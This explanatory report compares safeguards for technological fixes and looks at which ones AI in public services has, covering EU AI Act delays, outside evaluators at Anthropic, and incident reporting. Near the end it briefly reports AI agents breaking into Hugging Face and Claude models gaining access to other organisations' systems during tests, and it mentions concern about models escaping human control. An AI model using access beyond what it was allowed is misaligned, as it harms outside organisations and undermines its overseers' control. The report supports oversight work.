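Automation could raise or lower emissions from cars. Pérez-Ortiz cites an estimate that it reduces a car's operating emissions by 21 percent on average through smoother driving. If that saving applies to every mile, a 27 percent increase in driving would cancel it. At the low end of the 2019 forecast, emissions would fall by 19 percent, and at the high end they would rise by 16 percent. Another estimate she cites, which includes manufacturing and roads as well as extra travel, puts emissions from driverless electric cars about 8 percent above those of ordinary electric cars.

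Some of the extra travel would benefit people, especially those too old or disabled to drive. Empty cars circling to avoid parking charges would benefit almost nobody but their owners. A city that charged for every mile, with a higher rate for empty cars, could keep most of the safety gain and limit the extra traffic.

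## Which safeguards helped, and whether AI has them

Seven safeguards either limited the harm in the eight cases or were missing where the harm was worst: trials, monitoring, staged rollout, limits on total use, independent review, appeal and compensation, and money for upkeep. All of them have drawbacks. Many of the legal safeguards do not yet apply to AI in public services.

### Trials and monitoring

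A trial compares people who get a fix with similar people who don't, before everyone gets it. After a trial with unclear results, the University of Maryland withheld its AI study assistant from most students. Australian officials ran no such trial of Robodebt, although even a small one would have exposed the false debts. A trial takes staff time, and if the fix works, the comparison group misses the benefit during the trial.

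Trials are bad at finding rare or slow harms. If a fix injures one person in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 people has about a 10 percent chance of including even one victim. The swine flu vaccine that 40 million Americans received in 1976 caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can lead to paralysis, in roughly one recipient in 100,000. Doctors noticed the pattern only after mass vaccination had begun, and the government then stopped the programme.

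Catching such harms requires monitoring for effects that nobody intended. Long-running ozone records revealed the damage from CFCs, but in Bangladesh the well tests came decades late. The measurements are often cheap. About a third of tested wells in the affected districts exceeded the arsenic limit, so a test of just 20 randomly chosen wells would have had only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding none over the limit. The harder parts are knowing what to measure and continuing to pay for readings that show nothing unusual for years, as the ozone readings at Halley did at first.

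### Stopping, limiting and correcting a fix

In a staged rollout, officials introduce a fix in steps and decide after each one whether to continue. This let Amsterdam drop its welfare model after a pilot. Staging helps only if officials are free to stop, and stopping is difficult once a government has counted on the savings, as Australia's had with Robodebt. Staging also delays the benefits of a fix that works.

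A limit on total use can prevent harm that grows with the number of users, even when each device works well. Governments limited CFC production this way, but Punjab has never capped the groundwater its farmers pump. Such limits stop some uses that people value. Officials can enforce them only if they can measure the total, which is much easier at a few chemical factories than at a million farm pumps.

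Rules may need to change as scientists learn more. The Montreal Protocol lets governments tighten deadlines when experts advise it, and smallpox staff could change their methods, but the malaria campaign had to follow a standard plan. Frequent revisions are expensive for companies, which may build a factory to meet one standard and then face a stricter one.

Appeals and lawsuits can compensate people, and the threat of them gives companies and agencies a reason to be careful. A court case ended Robodebt, but only after four years. Courts are less useful for slow harms, as Binod Sutradhar found when he sued over arsenic poisoning and lost. Liability can also delay a useful product. In 1976, insurers refused to cover the makers of the swine flu vaccine, and vaccination began only after Congress made the federal government liable for claims.

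Maintaining a technological fix takes money every year, indefinitely. Malaria returned to many places after donors and governments cut their programmes, while the Montreal Protocol's fund has kept paying poorer countries to change refrigerants. Such spending is hardest to defend when it works, because voters no longer see a problem.

### How common are false alarms?

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, collects many more cases of harm. The first volume covers 14 hazards, including radiation, which was reported to cause injuries as early as 1896, and asbestos, which drew a credible warning in 1898. The agency points out that the costs of prevention are usually clear and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing are vague, widely spread and mostly in the future.

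The editors chose cases in which people had ignored a warning, so the collection can't show how often warnings are right. They had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them listed in a few works.

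Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk, and if later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67 percent) that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they used international scientific reviews where possible, then national reviews, then journal articles. Only four cases qualified:

- the 1976 swine flu vaccinations
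- a 1977 American rule requiring warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener
- American reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs
- a 1971 American decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned

The danger was real in about a third of the 88 cases, including acid rain. The evidence was still unsettled in another third. The rest included alarms that led to no regulation and cases where reducing one risk would have increased another. Nitrites in bacon, for example, can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. American regulators lowered the permitted amount instead of banning them.

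Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. Their work is good evidence that critics of regulation had exaggerated, but it doesn't show how common false alarms are. That would require following up a representative sample of precautionary rules. The ignored warnings in *Late lessons* were not a representative sample either. The count also depends on a strict definition of a false alarm. If governments had acted in all of the roughly 29 unsettled cases, and half of those risks proved not to exist, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to about 19.

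Acting on what turns out to be a false alarm can still be reasonable. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu strain similar to that of 1918, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of $135 million. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about 33,000 lives and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have completely prevented a similar loss, it was worth the money as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 3.5 percent.

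One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. This would have postponed the irreversible step of injecting up to 200 million people. Other officials thought distribution would then take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. Storing the vaccine would have been better in 1976, when no pandemic came, but if one had come, the delay could have led to many deaths.

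Critics of precaution have long argued that delay can kill. After a small study suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, Roger Bate said that cautious propaganda about vaccines had harmed children. John Graham argued that the United States became more dependent on fossil fuels because it stopped building nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Hansen and Tickner answer that no regulator restricted the vaccine, and that utilities had already postponed 122 of 191 planned nuclear projects by late 1975, mostly for financial reasons.

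Those answers are fair, but they don't remove the general problem. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to vested interests, but delay does harm even when the people who point it out have a stake in the matter. Green Revolution seeds probably saved millions of children, so waiting decades for proof of safety would have been disastrous. Safeguards that work alongside a fix, such as testing each well as soon as it is drilled, avoid most of the delay.

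### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why new technologies are hard to control. At first, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify changing it. By the time the harm is clear, "control has become costly and slow", because factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, the effects are hard to know early partly because many appear only once people use the technology widely.

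Collingridge advised making choices that are easy to correct instead of relying on better forecasts. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that he also advised keeping several options open and choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few huge plants. He accepted that this flexibility usually costs more.

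The dilemma describes CFCs well, since nobody knew of the harm until whole industries depended on them. It fits Robodebt and DDT resistance less well, because people had warned of those problems before the programmes began. A fix can also be easy to correct technically but not politically, as with Punjab's free farm electricity. Genus and Stirling argue that people who cite the dilemma often neglect Collingridge's wider aim of giving people outside the established interests more say over technology.

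When a public agency uses AI, its ability to correct a mistake may depend on whether it keeps its experienced staff. Amsterdam could return to its old procedure because it still had caseworkers who knew it. An agency that has dismissed such people might have to keep a faulty system running while it hires and trains replacements.

### The US Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once had an agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to give lawmakers early information about the probable benefits and harms of new technologies (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, 2020). Congress created it in 1972, and six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, supervised it. It produced about 750 reports and other documents, which explained the options without recommending a specific policy.

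Some members of Congress found this work authoritative, but others complained that it was slow or biased, or that it duplicated other agencies' work. After Republicans won control of Congress, they decided to abolish the Office of Technology Assessment to save money. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes a Senate Republican committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties. The office closed on 29 September 1995, according to its own history, *The OTA Legacy*. Its final full-year budget was about $21 million.

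The office could inform Congress, but it had no power to tighten a rule, and its survival depended on the politicians it advised. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so lawmakers could revive it by funding it. The House approved $6 million for it in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of the work. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then announced plans to expand its team.

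### Which safeguards AI has in late 2026

The table covers AI in public services, schools and energy use. Most of the legal protections it lists are in the EU, which has the most detailed AI law.

| Safeguard | In law | Voluntary | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials before use | EU testing and rights assessments for high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Trials by some schools, cities and companies | A general duty to show that AI works better than what it replaces |
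| Monitoring | EU duty to monitor high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Company disclosures and public trackers | Regular measurement of slow effects, such as weaker learning |
| Staged rollout | No general duty | Pilots in some cities and universities | Required decisions on whether to continue |
| Limits on total use | EU cap on emissions from power stations | Contracts for clean power | A similar national cap in the United States |
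| Independent review | EU scientific panel; the European Commission can extend the high-risk list | Outside evaluators at some AI companies | Similar powers to tighten rules in most other countries |
| Appeal and liability | EU right to contest fully automated decisions; ordinary appeals | Extra human checks | Quick compensation for false debts |
| Upkeep | No dedicated fund | Company spending on evaluation | Secure long-term budgets for checking AI in public services |

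The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies many systems that help decide on welfare benefits, grade students or select job applicants as high-risk. Developers must test and monitor these systems, and before using them, public bodies must assess how the systems could affect people's rights. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The change took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

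The deadline was delayed because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet chosen their regulators, but this leaves a 16-month gap while public agencies adopt more AI. Some older systems have even longer, including AI components of certain large EU databases, which have until 31 December 2030, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Act would probably not have covered a scheme like Robodebt, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

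A White House memo of April 2025 told US federal agencies to test and monitor AI that has important effects on people, and to give those people a way to appeal. A memo is weaker than a law because a president can withdraw it, and this one does not cover the state governments that run many welfare programmes.

### Outside evaluation

Outside evaluation of the most advanced models is mostly voluntary. METR, a non-profit research organisation, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports assessing the risks of its own models. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

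In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither.

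A METR team has since gained access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto the team's findings. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

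METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see that METR and Anthropic disagreed, but can't fully check who was right.

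Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work inside companies, because testing only the final version of a model misses dangers that arise during development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do such work itself, but the argument is sound. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. But access is not enough, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

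It is also unclear who should pay for independent evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding it. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Together that is about $400 million a year, roughly ten times the Office of Technology Assessment's final full-year budget after adjusting for inflation. However, a company that pays for its own evaluation can withdraw the funding.

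AI companies have pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside evaluators, but an outside evaluator such as METR can't tighten a rule the way the parties to the Montreal Protocol can. METR's reviews of Anthropic also concern catastrophic risks, so they would not show whether an AI tutor harms learning or a benefits office using AI wrongly accuses people.

### Incident reporting

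The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and California passed a law with a similar requirement in 2025. The Act's broader reporting duty covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, including some violations of people's rights, but it will probably have little effect until the postponed rules apply.

Companies also disclose incidents themselves. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described three cases in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, which the company's first search of about 141,000 records had missed. Staff discovered the gap while preparing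 records for METR. They then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

This suggests that outside scrutiny can help even before the evaluators start, because it gives a company a reason to check its own work. But incident reports work best for sudden, obvious events such as a break-in. If an AI tutor slightly lowered the exam scores of a million students, no single result would look like an incident. To detect the drop, schools would need to compare students who used the tutor with similar students who did not.

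### Appeals and compensation

EU data protection law already generally lets people ask for human review when a fully automated decision has serious effects on them. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling makes it harder for an organisation to avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

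The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays an important part in a decision, but this too will probably matter little until December 2027. Even with an explanation, Robodebt's victims would still have had to disprove their debts, so a fair appeal would also require the agency to prove its claim before collecting money.

Compensation is a larger gap. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that apply to software, including AI. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a false debt or a wrongly refused benefit. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so a family that loses money because of a faulty welfare system will usually have to rely on national courts, as the Dutch parents did.
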